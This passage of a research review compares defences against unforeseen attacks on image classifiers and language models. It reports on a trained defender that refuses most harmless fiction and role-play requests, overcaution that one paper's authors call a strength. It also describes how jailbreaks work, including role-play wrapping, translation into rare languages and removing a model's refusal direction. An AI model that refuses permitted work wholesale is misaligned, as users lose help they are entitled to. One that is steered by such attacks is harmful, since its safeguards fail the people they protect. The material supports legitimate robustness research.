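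This method is meant to defend against attackers who use any of the three norms, all of which appear in training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether such methods also help against other attacks. They used a related method, meta noise generation, which trains a second network to generate noise that makes the classifier robust to all three norms. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, which has eight test attacks, none of them an ordinary norm attack on pixels.

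| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 86.1 | 41.5 |
| L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Meta noise generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L2, 0.5, with generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| L∞, 4/255, with generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

The measured benefit of meta noise generation depends on the baseline. In their main text, Kaufmann and colleagues compare its score of 51.1 with 21.4 for an L2-trained network, a gain of 29.7 points. But that network's adversarial training was probably very weak, because its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as after ordinary training. Their appendix also lists an L∞-trained network that scores 39.8, which reduces the gain to 11.3 points. The fairest comparison is with the best network in the table trained on one norm, without extra images or augmentation. It scores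 45.8, so the gain is 5.3 points.

Using more training images improved robustness to unseen attacks as much as training on more norms. The networks in the last two rows were trained on one norm with a set of generated images a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10. They matched meta noise generation against unseen attacks and had higher clean accuracy. PixMix, an augmentation that mixes training images with other pictures, raised the UA2 of an L∞-trained network from 41.4 to 47.4, although PixMix without adversarial training scored only 15.0 (on a smaller network). More varied training images and adversarial training seem to complement each other here.

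### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) observed in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that unseen attacks all leave the image looking much the same to a person. If a program could measure how different two images look, a developer could train against every change that keeps this difference below some limit. A single threat model would then cover warping, recolouring and pixel noise.

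No exact measure of visible difference exists, so perceptual adversarial training uses an estimate. It runs both images through an image classifier and measures the distance between their activations inside the network:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for image x. The attacker may choose any x′ for which d(x, x′) is at most ε. Training is otherwise unchanged.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes. It scored a UA2 of 26.2, compared with 25.0 for the best L2-trained network, 17.5 for an L∞-trained one and 3.2 for an ordinary one. Clean accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 71.6% for the L2-trained network. Their main text lists 22.6 as the best UA2 for a norm-trained network, which would make the gain 3.6 points instead of 1.2. Either way, training against a threat model designed to cover all visible changes scored only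 slightly higher than plain L2 training.

Part of the difficulty may be that a distance based on one classifier's activations can be small for images that look different to people and large for images that look alike. Searching for adversarial images is also harder because the boundary of the allowed set has no simple shape to project onto.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) introduced a penalty called variation regularisation, which grows with the largest difference between the network's outputs for two attacked versions of the same image. Adding it to the method raised UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5 but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

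### Adding new attacks over time

Developers may not need to anticipate every attack if they can update a network quickly when a new one appears. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are trained against one attack, then fine-tuned briefly each time someone discovers another. The network should have some resistance to each new attack before the update and keep its resistance to earlier ones afterwards.

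Their method rests on a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses, with L₁ the larger. Let d₁ and d₂ be the furthest each attack can move the network's class scores from their values on the clean image, averaged over images. Then, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D

M is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. The argument has two steps:

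1. For any image, the losses under the two attacks differ by at most M times the distance between the two sets of attacked scores.
2. That distance can't be longer than a detour through the clean image's scores, which is at most d₁ + d₂.

If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be close. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λd to the training loss, where d is the distance for the attack in use and λ sets the penalty's strength. They approximate d with a single search step.

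The bound only loosely supports the penalty. During the first round of training, the developer can reduce d for the known attack but can't measure it for an unknown attack, which may still change the scores a lot. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good performance, since a network that gives every image the same scores has no gap but is useless.

The bound can also be loose. For the usual classification loss, M can reach √2 (about 1.4). If two attacks move the scores by 1 and 2 units, the bound allows a gap of 4.2, while a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

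Dai and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L2 noise, then fine-tuned it on warping, L∞ noise and colour changes in turn. In the runs shown in the table, they used only the newest attack at each stage after the first. Each cell gives accuracy (%) without the penalty, then with it.

| Stage | Clean | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2 | 91.17 / 89.43 | 69.7 / 69.84 | 2.08 / 48.23 | 28.41 / 34.00 | 44.94 / 65.46 |
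| Then warping | 80.89 / 87.24 | 45.45 / 62.22 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.09 / 21.4 | 41.98 / 70.87 |
| Then L∞ | 87.99 / 88.74 | 70.53 / 69.15 | 11.17 / 47.33 | 41.63 / 42.08 | 63.46 / 68.62 |
| Then colour | 90.41 / 90.45 | 66.47 / 61.58 | 3.93 / 25.77 | 29.6 / 27.43 | 69.03 / 69.26 |

In the first row, every attack except L2 is unseen. The penalty raised accuracy by 46 points under warping, 21 under colour changes and 6 under L∞ noise, but lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. It increased training time from 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

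The second row shows the clearest negative transfer. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on warping cut accuracy under L2 noise by 24 points. It also cut accuracy under L∞ noise, which the network had not yet trained on, from 28.41% to 6.09%. With the penalty, accuracy fell by 8 points under L2 noise and 13 points under L∞ noise, and rose by 5 points under unseen colour changes.

The penalty slowed this forgetting but didn't stop it. By the last stage, accuracy under warping had fallen to 25.77%, and the penalised network was less accurate than the unpenalised one on both L2 and L∞ noise.

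Continuing to train on the old attacks works better. Dai and colleagues adapted a method by Croce and Hein that draws one known attack for each batch, favouring those with higher loss. They measured union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. After all four attacks, the adapted method reached 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it. Fine-tuning on the most damaging known attack for each image reached 36.02% without the penalty, though its last stage took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4.

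Among models trained on all four attacks from scratch, the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.44%, after 61 hours of training. The penalised sequence took 27 hours in total and had a higher average accuracy, 58.85% compared with at most 54.5% from scratch. But training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The large gains in the first row don't carry over to a wider test. Dai and colleagues trained networks on L2 noise alone and tested them on twelve attacks, including the eight from the 2023 benchmark, with λ reduced from 1 to 0.5. The penalty raised average accuracy from 44.25% to 48.92%, and union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all twelve attacks, from 0.10% to 5.94%. Accuracy under warping was 17.44%, far below the earlier 48.23%, so the benefit may depend heavily on λ.

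Random noise did about as well in that test. Penalizing how far uniform random noise moves the scores, without searching for a damaging change, gave an average of 49.16% and a union accuracy of 6.23%. However, the penalty lowered accuracy under the L2 attack used in training from 70.02% to 66.66%, and it often reduced union accuracy when Dai and colleagues used it during fine-tuning. Much of the benefit against unseen attacks therefore seems to come from making the network's outputs smoother, which doesn't always require searching for an attack.

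### Choosing which attack to train on

With 21 known attacks, training on all of them at every step is very slow. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play while still learning what each one pays. Each attack is a machine, and the payout is an improvement in robustness. Their method fine-tunes an already robust network, choosing an attack at each step as follows:

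1. Measure how quickly the loss under each attack has been falling. A faster fall earns a higher reward.
2. Adjust the reward for side effects. When the loss under attack B has changed since B's last turn, divide the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, according to how often each was used.
3. Turn the total reward R into a score, exp(αR) + √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of choices so far, n is the number of times this attack has come up, and α sets how much rewards matter.
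4. Draw the next attack at random, with probabilities proportional to these scores times any weights the developer has set.

The square root term gives rarely used attacks a larger bonus, so they continue to be chosen. After 2,000 choices, the bonus is 0.55 for an attack used 50 times and 0.28 for one used 200 times. The second step is cruder because it gives equally used attacks the same share of the credit, whether they helped or harmed.

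The table compares the original networks with this method and with picking attacks at random. Robust accuracy (%) is a weighted average over the 21 attacks, shown with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random choice | Calibrated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.51 | 51.41 ± 0.40 | 51.79 ± 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.61 | 27.53 ± 0.46 | 27.99 ± 0.37 |
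| House numbers (SVHN) | 40.20 | 55.91 ± 0.73 | 57.76 ± 0.67 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from simply including the attacks in training. The bandit adds less than half a point on the two CIFAR sets, which could be chance, and a more convincing 1.9 points on SVHN. Removing the side-effect term lowered the SVHN result to 55.77, about the same as random choice. Calibrated sampling took 40 minutes on average, while averaging the loss over all 21 attacks at each step took 13 hours and did no better.

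All 21 test attacks were available during fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues call them unforeseen because the network's original training didn't include them. The results therefore show that a network can learn to resist many attacks with little compute, but not that it would resist an attack left out of fine-tuning. One experiment is relevant to that question because it added the non-norm attacks to fine-tuning in groups of three. Adding edge noise, fog and texture removal slightly reduced robustness to a group that was still unseen (whirlpool distortion, polka dots and noise confined to bars across the image).

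### Partial, absent and negative transfer

Evidence is mixed on whether the similarity between two attacks predicts how well robustness to one carries over to the other. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an L∞-robust network on eleven attacks in sequence, for three passes through the data each, and measured how each round changed accuracy under all eleven. Training on L∞ noise raised accuracy under L2 noise by 7.7 points, but training on L2 noise lowered accuracy under L∞ noise by 10.5 points, so a symmetrical measure of similarity can't predict both results.

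Training on Gabor noise raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the eleven attacks, while training on the JPEG attack lowered it by an average of 9. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gabor noise teaches generally useful features. The order of training may also matter, because a round that follows a harmful one can raise accuracy by restoring robustness that the network had just lost. Starting every round from the same network would show whether the order affected the results.

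The table sorts the clearest cases by what happened to accuracy (%) under an attack that the network had not trained on.

| Transfer | Training | Unseen attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | L2 noise, ResNet-50 | JPEG | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Partial | L2 noise, ResNet-50 | Snow | 0.1 | 15.4 |
| Almost none | L2 noise, ResNet-50 | Gabor noise | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Almost none | L2 noise, ResNet-50 | Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.3 |
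| Negative | Warping, after L2 noise | L∞ noise | 28.41 | 6.09 |

An ordinary network that trains on pixel noise for the first time usually gains some robustness to unseen attacks too (partial transfer), partly because it had almost none to lose. Training reduces robustness to other attacks (negative transfer) mainly when the network is already robust and developers increase the perturbation budget too far or switch to a different attack. Developers therefore need to retest a deployed model after every update, against both the old attacks and some it has never trained on.

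## Experiments on language models under unseen jailbreaks

Language models trained against one kind of jailbreak usually refuse some other kinds as well, much as image classifiers trained on pixel noise resist some snow and warping. The protection is uneven, and some of it comes from training to refuse plain harmful requests rather than from the attacks used in training. Some of it also comes with more refusals of harmless requests or worse answers in general. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

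*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types by how they work. Some use the target model's gradients or output probabilities to search for text that gets past its safeguards. Others modify ready-made templates, use a human-devised strategy such as persuasion, or have a second language model write and revise the prompt. The remaining types scramble the text, exploit a weak spot such as a rarely used language, or spread the request over several turns of conversation.

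### Prompts from one family

R2D2 (2024) applies ordinary adversarial training to jailbreaks. It keeps a pool of harmful requests, uses GCG to find strings of characters that make the current model comply with them, and trains the model to refuse the requests with those strings added. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do et al., 2025) compares R2D2 with plain refusal training, which uses harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates (%) for Mistral-7B on 400 harmful requests. AutoDAN, one of the attacks, generates readable prompts by combining and mutating earlier ones.

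| Attack | Original model | Plain refusal training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used to train R2D2) | 63.5 | 57.5 | 22.7 |
| AutoDAN | 77.4 | 50.1 | 27.4 |
| PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 72.9 | 15.3 | 19.2 |

R2D2 lowered PAIR's success rate by 30 points compared with the original model, but plain refusal training lowered it by 26 points without any jailbreaks, so the drop is weak evidence of transfer from GCG. Refusal training also did slightly better than R2D2 against human-written jailbreaks. Training on GCG prompts gave a large benefit only against AutoDAN. AutoDAN's text looks nothing like GCG's strings, but Xu and colleagues class both as attacks that search using signals from inside the model, so AutoDAN may not test transfer to a very different attack.

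The pattern was different for Llama-3-8B. Plain refusal training barely changed PAIR's success rate (29.9% to 29.1%), while R2D2 lowered it to 19.4%. R2D2 improved less on refusal training against GCG itself, lowering the success rate from 28.3% to 22.5%. How far robustness carries over therefore depends on the model as well as on the two attacks.

R2D2 also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, the set of safe requests that sound unsafe, Mistral's compliance fell from 92.4% to 80.0% after R2D2 and to 88.4% after plain refusal training. R2D2 takes a lot of compute too, because GCG has to try so many candidate strings. Yu and colleagues put it at 2,566 forward passes through the model per training step, compared with one for plain refusal training.

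### Rewrites found by reinforcement learning

CHASE, published in June 2026, tries to cover more ground by using attacks that a second model finds for itself. Markasserithodi and colleagues told this attacker only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its purpose, and rewarded it with

R = S × I

where S, from 0 to 1, measures how useful an answer the rewrite drew from the target, and I, also from 0 to 1, measures how well that answer serves the original purpose. Multiplying matters because the easiest way to get an answer is to drop the harmful part. A rewrite that does this might score S = 0.9 and I = 0.1. Its average is 0.5, the same as for a rewrite that scores 0.5 on both, but its product is only 0.09, against 0.25.

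The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the same model then became the defender. Its training had two stages:

1. The defender practised on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had worked against it. It received a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for a well-explained refusal.
2. The researchers sampled many replies to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on these. They mixed in refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

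The second stage was necessary because the reinforcement learning method trains the model by comparing several replies to the same prompt. The model nearly always refused the plain requests and nearly always complied with the rewrites, so the replies seldom differed enough to learn from. After the first stage, it refused only 48% of the rewrites.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five attacks it had not trained on, using 100 harmful requests from each of two collections, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The mean StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful the answers are to an attacker, fell from 0.479 to 0.272. They also trained a defender in the same way on prompts from PAIR. The table averages the published scores over the two collections. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once, PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the translation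 attack puts the request into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

CHASE cut the defender's average score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR prompts. These figures understate the difference in transfer, because the PAIR-trained defender's average includes the attack it trained on. Over the other four attacks, its mean score fell by only 9%, while the CHASE defender's fell by 51%. Training on PAIR hardly helped even against TAP, which also uses a language model to revise prompts, so training on one attack doesn't guarantee protection against others of the same broad type.

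The choice of requests may have made the test slightly easier. According to one appendix, the attacker's 1,000 training requests came only from BeaverTails, but according to another, they came from both BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. If the second is correct, the defender may have been trained on some of the test requests, though not on the attacks applied to them.

### Where CHASE is weak

The CHASE defender's weakest result among the stronger attacks is against PAIR, and the score overstates its improvement. On JailbreakBench, the defender refused 11% of PAIR prompts, the same as the original model. Its score fell from 0.705 to 0.565 only because its answers were less convincing or less specific. On BeaverTails, refusals rose from 8% to 15%. With answers of the same quality, the extra refusals would have lowered the score from 0.629 to about 0.58, but it fell to 0.451.

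On BeaverTails, the defender's refusals of AutoDAN prompts rose from 21% to 57%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in score. With PAIR prompts, the defender mostly gave worse answers rather than refusing more often.

Worse answers could be a side effect of a general loss of ability. The model's score on MT-Bench, which grades answers on a range of subjects out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The losses were largest in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text held up well. A fair measure of robustness shouldn't count a general loss of ability as a gain, because it makes the model less useful to everyone, not just attackers.

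On JailbreakBench, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and refusals fell from 92% to 77%. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that the score is still low. The PAIR-trained defender got worse by about the same amount, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened refusals in these languages regardless of the attacks used. On BeaverTails, translated requests were slightly less effective against the CHASE defender than against the original model.

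With JailbreakBench's own judge, none of the ready-made PAIR or GCG prompts succeeded against the CHASE defender, but 27.8% of a set of hand-written jailbreaks did. PAIR scored about 0.5 when run against the defender itself, which shows that testing with a fixed list of prompts can reveal little. Two more rounds of training, in which attacker and defender took turns improving, lowered the mean StrongREJECT score to 0.115, and PAIR remained the most successful attack.

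### Refusing fiction

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe requests in XSTest. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give a figure for the original model. *AttentionSwitch* reports that the same Llama model, without a defence, wrongly refuses only 7.6% of these requests. The two evaluations used different automated judges, but that can't explain a drop of almost 50 points.

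The CHASE defender complied with 96% of requests about the privacy of public figures, 76% of requests for definitions and 68% of those about historical events. It complied with only 24% of requests containing figurative language and 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters. The attacker had learned to wrap harmful requests in stories and roles, and the defender seems to have learned to treat stories and roles as signs of harm.

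The model refuses most harmless requests involving games and stories, which Markasserithodi and colleagues call a strength because so many real jailbreaks rely on pretence. That may be acceptable in a banking assistant, but it makes the model no use to a novelist. The refusals don't give complete protection either, since most of the hand-written jailbreaks that still worked used role-play.

### Perturbing embeddings

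Continuous adversarial training, introduced by Xhonneux and colleagues in 2024, adds small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request instead of searching for jailbreak text, which is slow. It uses the gradient to find changes that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. FreeLB perturbs embeddings in much the same way, but to improve accuracy rather than to withstand attacks.

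This method trains on perturbed embeddings, which users can't type, so every real jailbreak is an unseen attack. Yu and colleagues tested it with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. The table gives success rates (%) for GCG, then PAIR, and includes two methods that perturb activations inside the model. Yu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training only on Llama, using a model another group had released, so its training data differed.

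| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 / 29.9 | 63.5 / 69.7 | 61.4 / 38.4 |
| Plain refusals | 28.3 / 29.1 | 57.5 / 43.4 | 54.7 / 29.5 |
| GCG prompts (R2D2) | 22.5 / 19.4 | 22.7 / 39.5 | not tested |
| Perturbed embeddings | 11.8 / 16.1 | 19.9 / 45.7 | 14.9 / 14.8 |
| Perturbed activations (latent) | 9.1 / 20.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Refusal feature removed | 13.3 / 11.5 | 16.6 / 21.8 | 11.6 / 8.8 |

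Perturbing embeddings protected Llama and Mistral from GCG better than training on GCG prompts (R2D2) did, and took far less compute (11 forward and 11 backward passes per step). With CHASE and PAIR, by contrast, a defender did best against the attack it had trained on. One possible reason is that compute limits how many strings R2D2 can generate, while perturbed embeddings cover many more directions around each request.

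The benefit is less reliable against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Training with perturbed embeddings halved PAIR's success rate on Gemma compared with plain refusal training, but slightly raised it on Mistral. A small change to the embeddings keeps the request close to its original form, so it poorly approximates an attack that replaces every word.

MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues, addresses this gap by combining discrete attacks, which change the words, with continuous ones. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that, in research on both continuous training and MixAT, models refused more harmless requests as the training attacks became stronger.

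### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training goes deeper into the network. Split a model into its early layers f, which turn an input x into a list of activations, and its later layers g, which turn these into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst g(f(x + δ)), while latent training looks for the worst

g(f(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and then adjusts the weights to give the right answer there. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that activations represent concepts more compactly than raw inputs do. Many different inputs could lead to the same harmful internal state, so training against that state might protect against all of them. The drawback is that some of the states reached in this way can't arise from any real input, and training on those may be wasted.

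Casper and colleagues tested three kinds of task, but not jailbreaks. On each, they compared latent training with training on adversarial changes to the input (or, for text, the embeddings) and with training on random changes to the activations.

- For an ImageNet classifier, the unseen attacks were 18 of those that Kaufmann and colleagues had developed, leaving out pixel noise.
- For a model that detects descriptions of injuries, they were texts that people had written to fool such a detector.
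- For Llama-2-7B, there were no unseen attacks in the usual sense. The researchers measured whether the model forgot undesirable text and "trojans", hidden trigger words planted during earlier training.

Each method's score was the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than training on altered pixels did on images, but by only 1.1% more on the injury texts. For trojans in Llama, latent training did better on one dataset and embedding perturbations did better on the other. Some settings of every method, including random noise, made the trojans harder to remove.

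Casper and colleagues also found negative transfer in an ordinary image network. Most versions fine-tuned on pixel noise became less robust to the 18 other attacks, although Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helps against other attacks. Casper and colleagues may not have seen this benefit because they fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

The Llama-3-8B model in the table comes from a later version of latent training, in which the perturbation is chosen to produce a harmful answer instead of just raising the loss. It resisted GCG better than any other version of Llama, but PAIR succeeded nearly twice as often against it as against the model trained by removing the refusal feature. It complied with 98.0% of the safe XSTest requests, so its robustness didn't come from refusing anything that sounded dangerous. But it had the lowest MT-Bench score of the Llama versions,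 6.54 compared with 7.24 for the original.

### Removing the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues looked for something that different jailbreaks have in common and trained against that. Their method builds on earlier evidence that a model's decision to refuse depends largely on one direction in its activations. To find this direction, subtract the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then scale the result to length 1. Call it r, and let h be the activations for one request. Then r · h measures how strongly the request registers as something to refuse. Removing the feature replaces h with

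h′ = h − (r · h) r + m r

where m is the average of r · h over harmless requests. If a harmful request has r · h = 5 and harmless ones average 1, the change moves the request from 5 to 1 along this direction and leaves everything else in h alone.

Successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved the activations in roughly this way. Yu and colleagues then took successful jailbreaks and set r · h back to its typical value for the original requests, and the attacks mostly failed on all three models. This is stronger evidence than a similarity between directions, because it shows that the jailbreaks depended on the shift.

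Training makes the same change to simulate an attack. For a share of the harmful requests in each batch, the program removes the feature (leaving out the m r term to save time) and trains the model to refuse without it. The model then has to recognise harm from what remains in h. The program recalculates r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction changes as the weights change. Training this way takes about half a forward pass more than plain refusal training and requires no gradient search.

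In the table, PAIR succeeded least often on every model after training with this method. The gap is clearest on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 45.7% after training on perturbed embeddings. The training used no jailbreak text, so the simulated attack seems to capture something that very different prompts share.

Yu and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the removal with 99 random changes of the same size and found that, for the last few layers, it did more damage than nearly all of them. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any deliberate change does more damage than a random one, and a gradient search might find a much more damaging one.

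The remaining failures fit this doubt. Some GCG prompts still worked by pushing the model into another language or very informal English, far from the standard English requests used to compute r. Hu and colleagues also found that translation gets past adversarially trained models, and translation weakened the CHASE defender on JailbreakBench. Yu and colleagues suggest computing r from more varied language.

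The method reduced ordinary performance very little. Llama scored 6.98 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.85 from plain refusal training, and complied with 97.6% of the XSTest requests. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest requests with suitable answers, while CHASE used only ordinary Alpaca instructions. The difference in over-refusal between the two methods may therefore be due as much to the harmless examples as to the attacks.

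### When the attacker has the weights

Anyone who can download a model can remove its refusal feature without writing a jailbreak. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded 53.3% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, 45.0% after latent adversarial training, 36.5% after training on perturbed embeddings, and 10.4% after training with the feature removed. Only the last method used this attack during training.

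*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) tested the same attack on Llama-2-7B. After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the model trained on perturbed embeddings refused 38.1% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the model given latent adversarial training. With 520 requests, the difference between the last two could be due to chance, but latent adversarial training clearly gave less protection than training on perturbed embeddings.

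The likely reason is that latent training made refusal easier to locate. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between the latent-trained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model. A direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking all three models. The latent-trained model was somewhat more robust against directions taken from the other models. Training can therefore protect a model from attacks built from other models' activations while leaving it just as vulnerable to attacks built from its own.

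### Simulating jailbroken states

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that simulates a wider range of attacks than removing one direction does. The method takes the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and moves them along directions found without any jailbreak examples, until they resemble the states of a model that is about to comply. It then trains a small added component to steer these states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The simulation and the training alternate, so the component keeps training on new states.

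The researchers tested this defence on three language models against six families of jailbreak, none of which were used in training, and attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy. This helps explain the low success rates, because a defence trained on simulated attacks should transfer only as far as those attacks resemble real ones.

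### Training without attack examples

If simulated attacks can replace real ones, a developer might not need attacks at all. *AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) directly tests this with a method that rescales 20% of a model's attention heads and leaves the weights unchanged. It used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests for each of five models. The harmful requests were either a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, or all of one kind.

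The models rejected 71% of test prompts without a defence, 96.44% with the plain-request version and 96.58% with the mixture, so both versions closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap to 100%. The table averages the published rejection rates (%) over the five models. The nine kinds of test prompt include plain harmful requests.

| Test prompts | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG prompts |
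|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
| All nine kinds | 71.2 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Training on some kinds of attack examples still helped against an unseen attack. PAIR prompts succeeded 6.2% of the time against a model trained on plain requests, but 1.5% of the time against one trained on human-written jailbreaks, although neither model was trained on PAIR prompts. Training on GCG prompts didn't help against PAIR. Both human-written jailbreaks and PAIR prompts disguise a request in ordinary language, while GCG adds strings of characters to it.

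The near-tie between plain requests and the mixture may be partly due to chance, because the training sets were so small. The DeepSeek-7B model trained on the mixture rejected only 73% of human-written jailbreaks, even though it had trained on five of them. The one trained on plain requests rejected 93%. Repeating the experiment with different sets of 15 requests would show how much the results depend on the examples chosen.

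Training on plain requests probably works because these models could already refuse. Without a defence, they rejected 90% of plain harmful requests, and the training used refusals of the kind each model already gave. A small adjustment can make that existing behaviour harder to switch off. There is less reason to expect this to work for behaviour that a model hasn't learned.

Other experiments suggest that training on plain harmful requests is not always enough to protect a model against unseen jailbreaks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, plain refusal training did almost nothing to protect Llama-3-8B from GCG or PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender in the CHASE experiments was also trained on about 800 plain harmful requests, yet it improved by only 9% against the four unseen attacks.

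The strength of the test probably explains much of this disagreement. Yu and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR against each trained model, while the table above uses prompts prepared in advance. *AttentionSwitch* also reports results under PAIR, where the average rejection rate of the models trained on plain requests fell from 93.8% to 81.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 98.3% to 78.3%, not far above the undefended model's 71.5%. Training on fifteen plain requests can therefore stop most existing jailbreaks, but it protects much less against an attacker who keeps trying.

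The form of the training matters as well. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples, with the mixture of attacks, rejected an average of 96.1% of harmful prompts, almost the same as with *AttentionSwitch*. But they gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests, and four of the five models fell to about 24% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. With *AttentionSwitch* trained on plain requests, the models still answered 98.5% of ordinary requests, and wrong refusals on XSTest rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

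### Attacks spread over a conversation

None of the tests of R2D2, CHASE, refusal-feature training and *AttentionSwitch* included jailbreaks that approach the harmful request gradually over several turns. This is one of the seven types of jailbreak, and among the most effective. Xu and colleagues found that one such attack, ActorBreaker, succeeded 61% of the time on average across ten models, including commercial ones.

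They also tested Circuit Breaker, a defence that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful requests. It changes the same kind of activations as the latent methods, though it isn't adversarial training. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped every successful attack that hid the request in a cipher and 76% of those by PAIR, but only 24% of those by ActorBreaker. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training contains mostly short, single exchanges, so long conversations differ from the conditions in which the model learned to refuse. Every defence in this section also trained mainly on single requests, so its results against PAIR or GCG don't reliably predict how well it would work in a long conversation.

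## What happens when attackers adapt to the trained system

Most held-out attacks were written before the defence they test, so they weren't designed to target weaknesses that the training left or created. When one attack fails, a real attacker looks for another, as PAIR did when it ran directly against the CHASE defender.

A fixed test set gives the average success rate over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only the best attack a search can find. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that this attacker found nothing within its search budget, so the budget has to be reported with the score. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads).

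### A blind spot in Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested defences for programs that play Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go should favour the defender, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can make only legal moves. The result of the game shows whether an attack worked, so nobody has to judge it.

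Several of the same researchers discovered the weakness by training an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and lets the attacker capture it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, who can capture the small group inside the ring first.

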